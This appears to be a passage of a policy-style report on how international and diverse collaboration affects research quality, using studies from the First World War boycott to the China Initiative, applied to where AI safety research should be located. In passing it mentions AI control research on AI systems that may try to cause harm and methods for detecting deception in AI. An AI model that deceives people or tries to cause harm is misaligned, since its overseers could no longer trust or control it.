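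The war disrupted science in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tested whether several of them explained the results. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they compared only scientists on the same side, in the same field and in the same year. Obituaries showed no unusual death rate among the exposed scientists.

Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side provide a stricter comparison, because the war interrupted that contact much less. Their output fell by about half as much, and the fall was not statistically significant. But in the main analysis the difference between the two falls was not significant either (p = 0.14). It became clearly significant only with a broader definition of leading research and the strictest controls. By 1927 the boycott was over and German journals reached Harvard almost as fast as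 before the war, yet the exposed scientists had still not caught up by 1930, so either the isolation did lasting damage or something else was holding their fields back.

Iaria and colleagues measured scientists' access to knowledge, not the mix of their teams. They classified scientists by the research their fields cited, so an American biochemist who always worked alone would still count as exposed. The results support the idea that foreign knowledge is valuable, but before 1914 scientists could get much of it by reading. Researchers can now get foreign papers in seconds, so a foreign coauthor has to offer something that the published literature doesn't.

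### Chinese researchers after the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. Journals stayed open, but joint projects became harder to fund and administer, and some scientists ended them to protect themselves. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, dates the peak of technical collaboration between the two countries to 2019, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

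Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American coauthors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. They selected both groups based on papers from 2008 to 2012, excluded anyone who had worked with coauthors from both regions, and followed both groups from 2013 to 2021.

The researchers with American partners lost about 6% of their yearly citations and 9% of their papers in top journals, relative to those with European partners. The number of papers they published fell by only about 1%. They were as likely as before to find new coauthors, but the new ones had weaker citation records than the Americans they had lost.

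Aghion and colleagues found that citations fell from China and the rest of the world as well as from the United States, though not from Europe. If the loss came only from an audience effect, it should have been concentrated in the United States. This is much better evidence against a pure audience effect than the earlier counts of third-country citations, because it comes from a change that the researchers did not choose, but it doesn't rule out prestige as an explanation.

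The losses also depended on the American partners' roles. In most laboratory sciences, the last author on a paper is the senior scientist who directs the work and provides the resources, and middle authors have supporting roles. Chinese researchers whose American partners had mostly been last authors lost 23% of their papers in top journals, while those whose partners had mostly been middle authors lost almost none. This pattern fits the loss of leadership, money and equipment better than a change in the mix of countries, because a middle author makes a paper just as international as a last author does. Another possible explanation is that the researchers with American middle authors kept more of their partners.

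The study by Aghion and colleagues estimates the value of particular partners, most of whom the Chinese researchers replaced. It doesn't isolate the effect of ethnic mix, because some of the American partners were probably Chinese by birth or descent. Aghion and colleagues also cite Flynn and colleagues (2024), who found that Chinese authors who cited American work and those who cited British work had similar trends in productivity after 2018. This suggests that the harm came from losing collaborators rather than from losing access to American ideas.

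The estimates for China as a whole are much less certain. Aghion and colleagues count American contributions by their share of the authors, so losing a paper with one American among four authors counts as losing a quarter of an American contribution. The affected researchers lost 0.004 American contributions to top journals per year but 0.016 papers in total, four times as much, as if losing the American author meant losing the whole paper. Between 2017 and 2021, American contributions fell from 12% to 7% of Chinese output in top journals. Multiplying that 5-point fall by four gives a total loss of 20%.

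This calculation assumes that losing an American partner harmed the average Chinese researcher as much as it harmed the researchers Aghion and colleagues selected for their dependence on Americans. Among those selected researchers, they directly measured a loss of about 355 papers a year, or 1% of China's output in top journals.

Another reason for caution is that the years after the shock include the COVID-19 pandemic, which would bias the results if it affected work with Americans and work with Europeans differently. Without statistical adjustments, the two groups often had different trends before 2018. Li and Wang (2024), who used a similar design, also found that Chinese researchers were harmed, but considerably less. The evidence on American researchers is less clear. Aghion and colleagues cite a study that found losses of similar size among American life scientists, but say in their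 conclusion that American researchers do not appear to have suffered.

### Cheaper flights and arranged meetings

Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, studied a change that made collaboration easier, unlike the war and the China Initiative. When the discount carrier Southwest Airlines opened a route between two American cities, fares fell by 17% to 19%. The researchers followed 758 pairs of chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and had coauthored at least once. They compared each pair's joint papers before and after Southwest connected their cities, using the different opening dates to separate the effect of the flights from general trends.

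The regression coefficient was 0.505, which means 66% more joint papers ($e^{0.505} = 1.66$), with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 110%. NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary of the working paper, reports an increase of about 50%, which appears to be the unconverted coefficient. The starting point was low, as the average pair published one joint paper every nine years.

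The evidence for a causal effect is good. Collaboration did not rise in the years before a Southwest route opened, or on routes that the airline abandoned within two years. Mathematicians, who rarely need each other's equipment, also wrote about 28% more joint papers after a route opened. Catalini and colleagues found similar effects when they added pairs of chemists who never wrote together.

Cheaper flights also changed what the chemists worked on. Catalini and colleagues report more high-quality and novel projects, and more that combined knowledge from different subfields. They explain this with a model in which a researcher chooses between a local and a distant partner. Suppose an idea has quality $q$ and the chance of success depends on how well the partner suits the project, with $p_L$ for the local partner and $p_D$ for the distant one. If $\alpha$ is the cost of effort and $t$ is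 the amount of travel, from 0 to 1, the payoffs are

$$\pi_{\text{local}} = \frac{(p_L q)^2}{2\alpha} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{distant}} = \frac{(p_D q)^2}{4\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)$$

when researchers choose effort and travel to suit themselves. If travel is too expensive to be worthwhile, the distant partner is the better choice only if $p_D$ is at least 41% higher than $p_L$. If travel is so cheap that $t$ reaches 1, an advantage of 15% is enough.

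In this model, distant collaborations do well partly because researchers pursue them only when the partner is unusually suitable. This differs from the selection of stronger authors, because a suitable partner improves the paper. The model also implies that researchers whom a funder pushes into distant partnerships would gain less than those who chose them, and might even lose.

Catalini and colleagues studied only chemists working in the United States and did not examine nationality or ethnicity. Their results concern access to suitable partners and are relevant to international teams only because those teams also face high travel costs.

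Even researchers in the same city face obstacles to collaboration. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran a randomised experiment among such researchers, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Anyone who wanted to apply for Harvard Medical School's medical imaging grants had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Afterwards every participant received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so pairs from the same room differed from pairs from different rooms mainly in whether they had met.

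Sharing a room raised the chance that two people applied for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. This increase comes from only about eight extra pairs, since 19 pairs from the same room applied together and about 11 would have done so anyway. In the main analysis, it is significant only at the 10% level.

The experiment is good evidence that researchers miss possible partners nearby, but it ended with the applications, so it can't show whether the new teams did better research. The meetings also didn't necessarily bring different kinds of people together, and seem to have helped mostly people who already had a subject in common. Among the pairs who applied together, 58% of those from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 27% of those from different rooms.

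### A theorem about diverse groups

None of these studies tests whether a group does better because its members are different. The best-known argument that it does is mathematical and comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagined a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is the best. Each problem solver starts from some solution, moves to one that is at least as good, and stops. In a group, members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until nobody can improve the solution.

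Hong and Page made three further assumptions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score.

They then proved that, if the pool of solvers is large enough, there is a group size at which a randomly chosen group outperforms a group of the individually best solvers.

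For example, suppose four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and half of all solvers are type A and half are type B.

| Starting solution | Type A reaches | Type B reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 |

In a large pool, the three best solvers are all of type A. They all get stuck at 3, so together they still average 3.75. A group with both types always reaches 4. Three solvers chosen at random usually include both types, and they average 3.81 overall. But two chosen at random average only 3.63, which is worse than two of type A. A random group does better than the best solvers only if it is large enough to be likely to include both types.

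In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial. The "best" group consists of copies of one solver, who can't help each other, while a big enough random group contains every type and by assumption can't get stuck. She also noted that the proof fails if two solutions have the same value. In Hong and Page's supporting computer simulation, ten random solvers scored about 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for the ten best. Thompson argued that the random group's advantage came from randomness, not diversity.

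Defenders have answered some of these points. Daniel Kuehn (2017) replied that the gap in the proof is easy to repair and that a simple theorem can still be useful. Daniel Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, ran simulations in which groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did better than random ones, so diversity seemed to matter. But Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page had used problems so irregular that skill at one said little about skill at another. On more regular problems, where expertise carries over, groups of the best solvers could do better.

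Thompson is right that the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. It still clearly illustrates why a second expert with the same training may add less than a weaker colleague who knows something else, but it can't show how often real teams are in that position. It also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution immediately and adopts it without effort, which language, distance and unfamiliar habits make difficult. The theorem concerns diversity of methods, and two people from different countries may or may not use different methods.

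### Experiments and meta-analyses on mixed teams

*Ethnic Diversity and Team Performance*, by Sander Hoogendoorn and Mirjam van Praag (2012), comes close to a direct test of how ethnic mix affects a team's performance. As part of a business degree in the Netherlands, 550 students started 45 real companies in teams of about 12. They had family origins in 53 countries, and 55% had a non-Dutch background. The researchers varied the share of non-Dutch members across teams and otherwise assigned students at random, so stronger students could not choose to join the more mixed teams.

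Moderate diversity made no difference to sales or profits. But once most of a team's members had a non-Dutch background, more diversity was associated with better results. Hoogendoorn and van Praag suggest that members of very mixed teams had more to learn from each other. Another possibility is that the few members with other backgrounds had little influence in teams with a large Dutch majority.

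With 45 companies, the experiment could detect only large effects. If half the companies were mixed and half uniform, the difference between the two groups would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment found no effect at moderate diversity, but this is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The benefit at high diversity is also uncertain, because it is based on even fewer companies.

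Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are much better at detecting small effects. Wagner and colleagues cite one by Stahl and colleagues (2010) that combined 108 studies of cultural diversity, covering 10,632 teams. More diverse teams were slightly more creative, with a correlation of about 0.16. The increase in conflict and the loss of cohesion were smaller still, at about 0.10. Diversity's correlation with overall performance was close to zero.

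These numbers are easier to interpret as a bet. Suppose someone picks two teams at random and bets that the more diverse one is also the more creative. If both characteristics follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning with a correlation of $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.16 gives a 55% chance, and a correlation of 0.10 gives 53%. With no correlation, the bet is a coin toss.

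*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Performance had a positive average correlation with demographic diversity (such as ethnicity and gender), job-related diversity (such as education and occupation), and cognitive diversity (such as differences in values and ways of thinking). Each correlation was below 0.1, which means the more diverse of two teams would perform better less than 53% of the time. The correlations were somewhat higher when the work was complex or called for creativity.

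Most of the studies in these meta-analyses observed existing teams, so selection could have made the correlations too high or too low. For example, a successful company may attract applicants from more countries, or a manager may give the hardest projects to the most diverse teams. The effects also vary a lot around the averages, and some teams probably gain or lose much more than the average.

### From student and company teams to research

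Research is complex and creative, so the higher correlations for complex, creative work are a better guide than the overall averages. Even a correlation of 0.16 could matter in research, where a few papers have most of the influence. If the correlation were causal and creativity followed a normal distribution, a team with average diversity would have a 4.8% chance of being among the most creative 5%, and a team one standard deviation more diverse would have a 6.6% chance. Greater diversity would therefore lead to noticeably more outstanding papers, though the typical paper would hardly improve.

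Other differences between the settings make the comparison less favourable to international research. The students in Amsterdam shared a course and could meet whenever they liked. Scientists in different countries usually can't, and remote teams tend to produce less disruptive work even when everyone lives in the same country. An estimate from teams that meet in person therefore leaves out one of the main disadvantages of working across borders.

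The students had also all chosen the same degree, so they differed mainly in family background. Scientists from different countries may differ more in their training than the students did, or hardly at all if they attended the same few doctoral programmes.

Finally, students and employees seldom choose their teammates, whereas researchers usually do. Random assignment removes selection bias, but it also removes the benefit of finding the right person, which cheaper flights seem to have given the American chemists. The Amsterdam experiment is therefore a better guide to what happens when an institution mixes people who would not have sought each other out. The losses after the China Initiative are more relevant to partnerships that researchers choose themselves, and were largest where the lost partner had been running the project.

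## What the evidence implies for where AI safety research is done

Most advertised jobs at organisations set up to work on AI safety are in San Francisco or London, but the people who write AI safety papers live in many more places. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. ETO's tables imply about 56,000 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024. To write that many, each of the 600 would have had to produce more than 15 a year, so most of the people writing them must work mainly on other subjects. A proposal to spread the field could therefore mean moving a small group of specialists or supporting a much larger number of academics who are already scattered.

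### Papers, money and coauthors

The table combines ETO's figures for all AI safety articles with its figures for top-cited ones. ETO counts an article as top-cited if it is among the 10% most cited from its year, so newer articles are at little disadvantage.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Top-cited articles | Top-cited share of the country's articles (calculated) |
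|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19% |

American articles average many more citations than Chinese ones, probably because they are older and include more of the extreme successes, but the two countries are level on this measure. India is still far behind, so the newness of its articles can't fully explain its low citation average. Australia does best. Foreign partners may partly explain this, because ETO uses whole counting and small countries tend to have more international papers. Every other country in the table grew faster than the United States, so AI safety publishing is spreading without any policy to that end.

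These numbers are rough. In its earlier analysis of 2018 to 2023, ETO put the American share of AI safety articles at 30%, compared with 21% in the newer tables. The number of American articles also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, when far more people were publishing. Changes in ETO's data or methods must explain much of the difference. ETO calls its figures estimates and leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

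Chinese organisations are less prominent in AI safety than in AI as a whole, according to the same analysis. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common author affiliation on papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, followed by Google. China also spreads its AI research over many institutions. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counts 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024.

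Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety funding by place, but acknowledgements in papers give a partial view. Of 2,328 safety papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 credit the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than about ten. These counts miss what companies spend on their own staff, which may well be the larger sum.

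Most AI safety research by Americans has no foreign coauthor, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Their foreign coauthors are most often in China, which overtook the United Kingdom in 2017. According to Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, nearly half of papers in AI as a whole had international coauthors by 2020, but the American rate was below the world average.

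*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) describes the United States and China as drifting apart, although their researchers write many AI papers together. The study compares the number of joint AI papers for each pair of countries with the number expected from how much each country collaborates in total. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but the 52 were 15% of Tunisia's international papers and the 198 were 5% of Italy's, so the French–Tunisian link counts as stronger. The number of joint American and Chinese papers is large because both countries have so many researchers, but it is smaller than expected, and the shortfall has grown since 2000.

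AI bias research, a neighbouring field, is even more concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The most common international pair, the United States and the United Kingdom, accounted for 29 papers.

### The nearest evidence on citations

No study appears to compare the citations of international and domestic AI safety papers. ETO publishes counts of joint AI safety papers for pairs of countries, but its *Documentation* for that dataset lists no citation figures. The dataset also omits any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, so the first collaborations of a new research centre would not appear in it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps coauthorship among 4,564 authors, but its subject is the separation between safety and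 ethics researchers.

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known result for AI in general. It analysed 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and matched joint papers by American and Chinese researchers with papers from each country that had no coauthors from the other. Throughout the period, the joint papers received more citations in their first two years.

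The United States and China are about the worst possible pair of countries for separating better work from the audience effect. The United States produced 25% of the AI papers in the data and China 18%, so a joint paper has a home audience in countries that produced 43% of the papers. China's strong home bias makes this advantage larger. Matching on the authors' records can't remove the advantage, because it comes from the partnership itself.

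Zhou and colleagues cover more countries. They fitted a logistic regression to 279,475 AI papers, defining a high-impact paper as one in the top 5% of its year by citations over five years. International papers had 47% higher odds of being high-impact when they controlled for the number of authors, the year, the subfield and company coauthors. The advantage fell to 24% when they also controlled for how well a paper's topics fit the existing specialities of its authors' countries. If 5% of domestic papers are high-impact, 24% higher odds mean that 6.1% of comparable international papers are.

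Neither figure is clearly right. For an international paper, the added measure is an average over the countries involved, so a partner from a country that is strong in the topic raises it. Holding it constant therefore removes part of what that partner contributes. But the regression doesn't control for the authors' earlier records, so even the 24% may largely reflect which researchers collaborate internationally rather than the effect of collaborating.

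Papers with company coauthors had a larger advantage than papers with foreign coauthors, at 34%, or 6.6% instead of 5%. Companies can supply computing power and data, but they can also hire researchers who already write highly cited papers.

The evidence from computer science as a whole adds less than its sample size suggests. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (Gómez-Espés, Färber and Jatowt, 2025) divided 3.2 million international papers into three groups by their authors' locations.

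| Authors' locations | Average citations | Median citations | Papers later retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only China, the EU and the United States | 27.0 | 6 | 0.03% |
| At least one of these and another country | 25.8 | 6 | 0.04% |
| Only other countries | 15.3 | 4 | 0.12% |

Gómez-Espés and colleagues conclude that China, the EU and the United States publish more relevant work than other countries. But they removed all domestic papers before the analysis, so their data can't be used to tell whether international papers do better than domestic ones. They also didn't adjust for team size, the age of a paper or its subject, and many papers in the data are labelled as physics or biology, for example, as well as computer science. Their table does suggest that citations depend on which countries collaborate. Adding a country outside these three to a paper made almost no difference to citations,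 but papers involving none of the three had far fewer.

If mixed teams do well because their members know different things, nationality is only a proxy for differences in knowledge. *Diversity of Expertise is Key to Scientific Impact* (Salatino, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) measured knowledge more directly. For each of 114,203 computer science papers, it compared the topics on which the coauthors had published in the previous five years and grouped coauthors with similar expertise. Teams with five or more groups wrote 3.0% of the papers with fewer than five citations and 9.7% of those with at least 150.

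The title overstates the finding, because a team needs at least five members to have five kinds of expertise, and Salatino and colleagues did not adjust for team size. The idea is still relevant to anyone deciding where to fund research. A group in Berkeley that lacks an economist or a cryptographer can probably find one there.

### From more places to safer AI

Several of these researchers draw practical conclusions. AlShebli and colleagues argue that the United States and China should promote movement and collaboration instead of suppressing them. Gallo and colleagues write that "the most productive science arises in integrated networks". Gómez-Espés and colleagues recommend a wider range of partners. None of them applies the point to the location of AI safety research, but the argument for doing so is easy to construct:

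- Mixed teams are cited more because their work is better.
- If researchers worked in more places, they would form more mixed teams.
- Work that is better by this measure makes AI safer.

All three claims have to hold, or the citation evidence gives no reason to spread the field.

The claim about quality is partly right for international teams. The REF scores and the losses of Chinese researchers after 2018 both point to some real benefit, though it depends heavily on the partner. For ethnically mixed teams within one country, the citation advantage is small in the better-controlled studies, and no study has shown that experts rate their papers higher.

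The claim about location is weaker, because researchers tend to write with people near them. Suppose each paper has two authors. In a share $k$ of papers, the authors deliberately team up with someone in their own country, and otherwise they pick a coauthor at random from the whole field. If $p_c$ is the share of the field in country $c$, then

$$\text{international share} = (1-k)\left(1 - \sum_c p_c^2\right)$$

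If $k$ is 0.8 and the field is split 70% to 30% between two countries, 8.4% of papers are international. If the field spreads over five countries with shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the figure rises to 13.6%. But if the new groups are more self-contained, so that $k$ rises to 0.9, 6.8% of papers are international, a smaller share than before the field spread.

Such an outcome is quite possible. Although China's research is widely spread, the international share of its papers has fallen. Europe has strong AI groups in several countries, but Gallo and colleagues found that the most productive EU members and the United Kingdom collaborate more than expected with less productive neighbours, but not with each other.

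Even if $k$ stays the same, the gain is small. In the example, the spread turns 5.2% of papers from domestic into international. If that raises each paper's chance of being high-impact from 5% to 6.1%, the field gains about six high-impact papers in every 10,000. The gain would be worth having if the gap were much wider. With the 16-percentage-point gap between India's international and domestic papers in CSET's data on the top 10%, it would be 83 in 10,000. However, that gap includes selection and the audience effect, and a new centre would not necessarily produce either of them for the field as a whole. The audience effect, for example, may only move readers from one paper to another, which leaves the total number of citations unchanged.

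The claim that more highly cited research makes AI safer has the least evidence behind it. Citations record use by other academics, but the value of a safety technique depends on whether AI companies adopt it and whether it works when they do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A technique like that will attract citations from people who want a more useful model, while a method for detecting deception in AI systems may interest only a few dozen readers and still matter more for safety.

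Citations to AI bias papers are also very uneven, with a median of 9 and an average of 93.5. If the same is true of safety research, where the research is done matters mainly because it affects a few outstanding projects, and averages over thousands of papers are a poor guide to those.

### Forum posts, company reports and access to models

Much AI safety research never enters the databases behind these studies because researchers publish it as forum posts, reports on company websites or workshop papers. Conference papers are a particularly poor guide to some newer topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at the three conferences, only nine were about AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

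Much of this unindexed work comes from organisations in San Francisco and London, so ETO's country shares probably make the field look more dispersed than it is. Forum readers can find a post from Nairobi as easily as one from Berkeley, often within hours, so a foreign coauthor may bring few additional readers, and any audience effect could be smaller than in journals. But readers with hundreds of posts to choose from may rely heavily on names they know, and those names mostly belong to people in a few cities.

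An internal study can lead an AI company to change its safeguards without ever being cited. Citation counts miss this effect, so comparing them can't show what the field would lose if its researchers left the companies.

Safety researchers who work away from AI developers might lose access to unreleased models, large-scale computing power and conversations with the people who train the systems. Outsiders can test a released model from anywhere, but experiments that change a model's training or examine its internal workings usually need the developer's cooperation or an openly available model. Remote contact can at best partly make up for the distance, since scientists in remote teams are less likely to help conceive the research.

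Citation rates vary among companies, though. ETO lists an average of 99.7 citations for AI safety articles from Microsoft but 45 for those from IBM, below the American average of 48.1. Articles from Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, average 90.3. The companies are not all in California, either. Articles from Alibaba and Tencent average 77.9 and 73.6, more than those from Meta. A centre in Hangzhou or London can be closer to a leading developer than one in a randomly chosen American city.

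### New centres, recruitment and joint grants

A funder who wants more international work could open research centres in new places, recruit people from abroad into existing centres, or pay for joint projects between researchers in different countries. The evidence is strongest for joint projects whose partners choose each other, and weakest for new centres.

Joint grants support coauthorship directly, so they don't depend on the doubtful assumption that location leads to collaboration. The best causal evidence, from cheaper flights and the China Initiative, also concerns coauthorship, but between partners who had chosen each other. A grant that requires a foreign partner may produce teams that collaborate in name only. It would be safer to pay for travel and long visits, and let applicants decide whether to work with a foreign colleague. Visits may also have lasting value, since international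 teams at AstraZeneca wrote more novel papers when their members had once worked at the same institution.

Cross-border AI safety projects carry risks that a joint paper on ecology does not. Bucknall and colleagues list four: the work may advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They consider joint research on shared protocols, and on ways to verify that others are keeping to an agreement about AI, relatively suitable even for rivals. Testing whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons is much less suitable, because the tests themselves involve secrets.

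It is still unknown whether a foreign partner is worth more than the same money spent at home. A large funder could test this by randomly assigning teams whose applications pass its quality threshold to receive the same amount of extra money for either a foreign or a domestic partner. Experts could later rate the results without seeing names or addresses.

There is surprisingly strong evidence that recruiting from abroad increases international coauthorship, but weaker evidence that it improves research quality. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved between the United States and China with scientists in the same country who had not, matching them on career length, output and citations. The table shows the percentage of their later papers that had a coauthor in the other country.

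| AI scientists | Had moved from the other country | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| In China, with coauthors in the United States | 54.5% | 2.8% |
| In the United States, with coauthors in China | 42.2% | 1.5% |

Suppose an American laboratory of ten people replaces two of them with recruits from China. If everyone follows these averages and writes the same number of papers, the share of papers with a coauthor in China rises from 1.5% to 9.6%. That is a bigger change than spreading over five countries produced in the earlier example, even though everyone in the laboratory still works in the same building.

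Part of the difference must come from projects the scientists began before they moved, and people with strong foreign ties may be more likely to move. The ties may also be less varied than they look. A classifier identified the names of 98.8% of the scientists who moved from China to the United States as Asian, and 96.0% of those who moved the other way. A paper by a recruit in Boston and former colleagues in Beijing is international, but its authors may share a background and much of their training.

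Recruiting researchers from abroad does not spread the field to other countries. It can weaken the source country's research community, at least until people return, and it works only as long as the host government grants visas. If the only goal is varied knowledge, however, recruitment has the advantage of avoiding distance, the best-documented drawback of international work.

Opening new centres has the least support from studies of coauthorship, because none of them tested what happens when a centre opens. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that a country is more likely to develop a speciality in an AI topic if it already specialises in related ones, meaning topics on which the same people tend to publish. Papers that fitted their country's strengths were also more likely to be high-impact. Those scoring 0.6 on the measure of fit were four times as likely to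 be high-impact as those scoring 0.1. Some of this difference is the advantage of working in a large research country, since a country with many specialities scores well on almost any topic. But the finding suggests that a safety centre in Japan, where robotics is strong, would do better to start with the safety of robots than to copy the agenda of a laboratory in California.

A centre in a country with little AI research would probably depend on partners elsewhere. Gómez-Espés and colleagues show how large the difference can be.

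| Country | Average citations of papers with China, the EU or the United States | Average citations of papers with other countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Kenya | 31.7 | 14.2 |
| South Africa | 28.3 | 14.3 |
| India | 21.2 | 15.7 |
| Brazil | 20.6 | 14.2 |

Kenya's papers with the large producers are cited more on average than India's or Brazil's, but papers by huge consortia may have lifted the Kenyan average. The difference therefore does not show that a Kenyan partner raises citations more than an Indian one. The evidence also does not show that a centre in Nairobi could double its impact by finding an American coauthor, because the researchers who have such coauthors are not a random sample. A funder who opens a centre should still budget from the start for visits and joint projects, because without them the new researchers may write mainly with each other.

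### Reasons that don't depend on citations

The stronger arguments for new centres concern people, governments and risk, and the argument about people is the most straightforward. AlShebli and colleagues counted about 105,000 AI scientists in China and about 94,000 in the United States by 2021, yet Chinese organisations have produced little more than half as many AI safety articles in English as American organisations. Many capable people can't get a visa or don't want to leave their families, and a centre near them could employ them whether or not they write with foreigners. This argument assumes that a shortage of suitable people holds the field back. But by one estimate, some AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests that the shortage is instead of places and perhaps of mentors. New centres anywhere would add places, but a distant one might find mentors even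 harder to recruit.

Researchers in a country can also advise its government in ways that foreigners can't, because they understand its institutions, speak its language and can obtain security clearance. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which needed qualified staff on both sides. They also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for monitoring nuclear tests. That work helped later arms control agreements, a benefit that citation counts don't measure.

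Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have been strengthening their AI research ties with both the United States and China. The United Kingdom and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the reverse. If the aim is to keep the two largest AI powers in contact, setting up AI safety research in Paris or Toronto looks better than expanding it further in London.

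Local knowledge can improve the research itself. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a standard of fairness developed in one society may fail in another. For example, a system that judges job interviews might treat direct eye contact as a sign of confidence, although many people in Japan consider it disrespectful. They also report, from their own work in Nepal, biases in language models that tests designed elsewhere may not detect. This is the most convincing form of the varied-knowledge explanation, because the researchers know something that a team in San Francisco would have trouble finding out. It applies much more to work on how AI systems affect particular societies than to work on topics such as the mathematics of neural networks.

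Resilience is another good reason to spread AI safety research across countries, because it makes a disastrous loss much less likely, though it does not reduce the average loss. Suppose each country has a 10% chance over some period of adopting a policy that halves its AI safety research. If the whole field is in one country, the expected loss is 5%, with a 10% chance of losing half. If the field is spread equally over five countries whose policies are independent, the expected loss is still 5%, but the chance of losing half falls to one in 100,000. This protection is worthwhile if the work is urgent and slow to rebuild. The actual protection would be smaller because governments often react to each other, and smaller still if all the centres relied on the same American funder.

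### The case for concentration

AI safety has few specialists. If 600 technical researchers were divided equally among twenty cities, each city would have thirty to cover everything from interpretability to the testing of dangerous capabilities, and many would have no colleague nearby working on the same problem. Newcomers would suffer most, because they learn much of the craft by working beside experienced people, who are the scarcest resource in a field that has nearly tripled in size in three years.

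Concentration also makes it easier for researchers to change their minds. In a city with several laboratories, a researcher can leave a failing project for a better one without moving house, and can find critics for a new idea within a day. Harvard's experiment with arranged meetings showed that proximity alone doesn't guarantee this, but such meetings are much easier to arrange in one city than across twenty.

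People who see each other constantly may come to share the same assumptions, and there is little evidence on how serious this problem is in AI safety. Many academics elsewhere publish on the subject, and their work provides some protection if the specialists read it. A funder could encourage that without relocating anyone, by paying for critical reviews from researchers outside the main cities or for long visits in both directions.

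How geographically concentrated safety research should be also depends on the work. Evaluations that need unreleased models and classified information gain little from a new centre far from the companies and agencies that hold them. Research on verifying international agreements benefits more from being spread across the participating countries, because a verification method is of little use unless experts in each country trust it, and they are more likely to trust a method they helped design.
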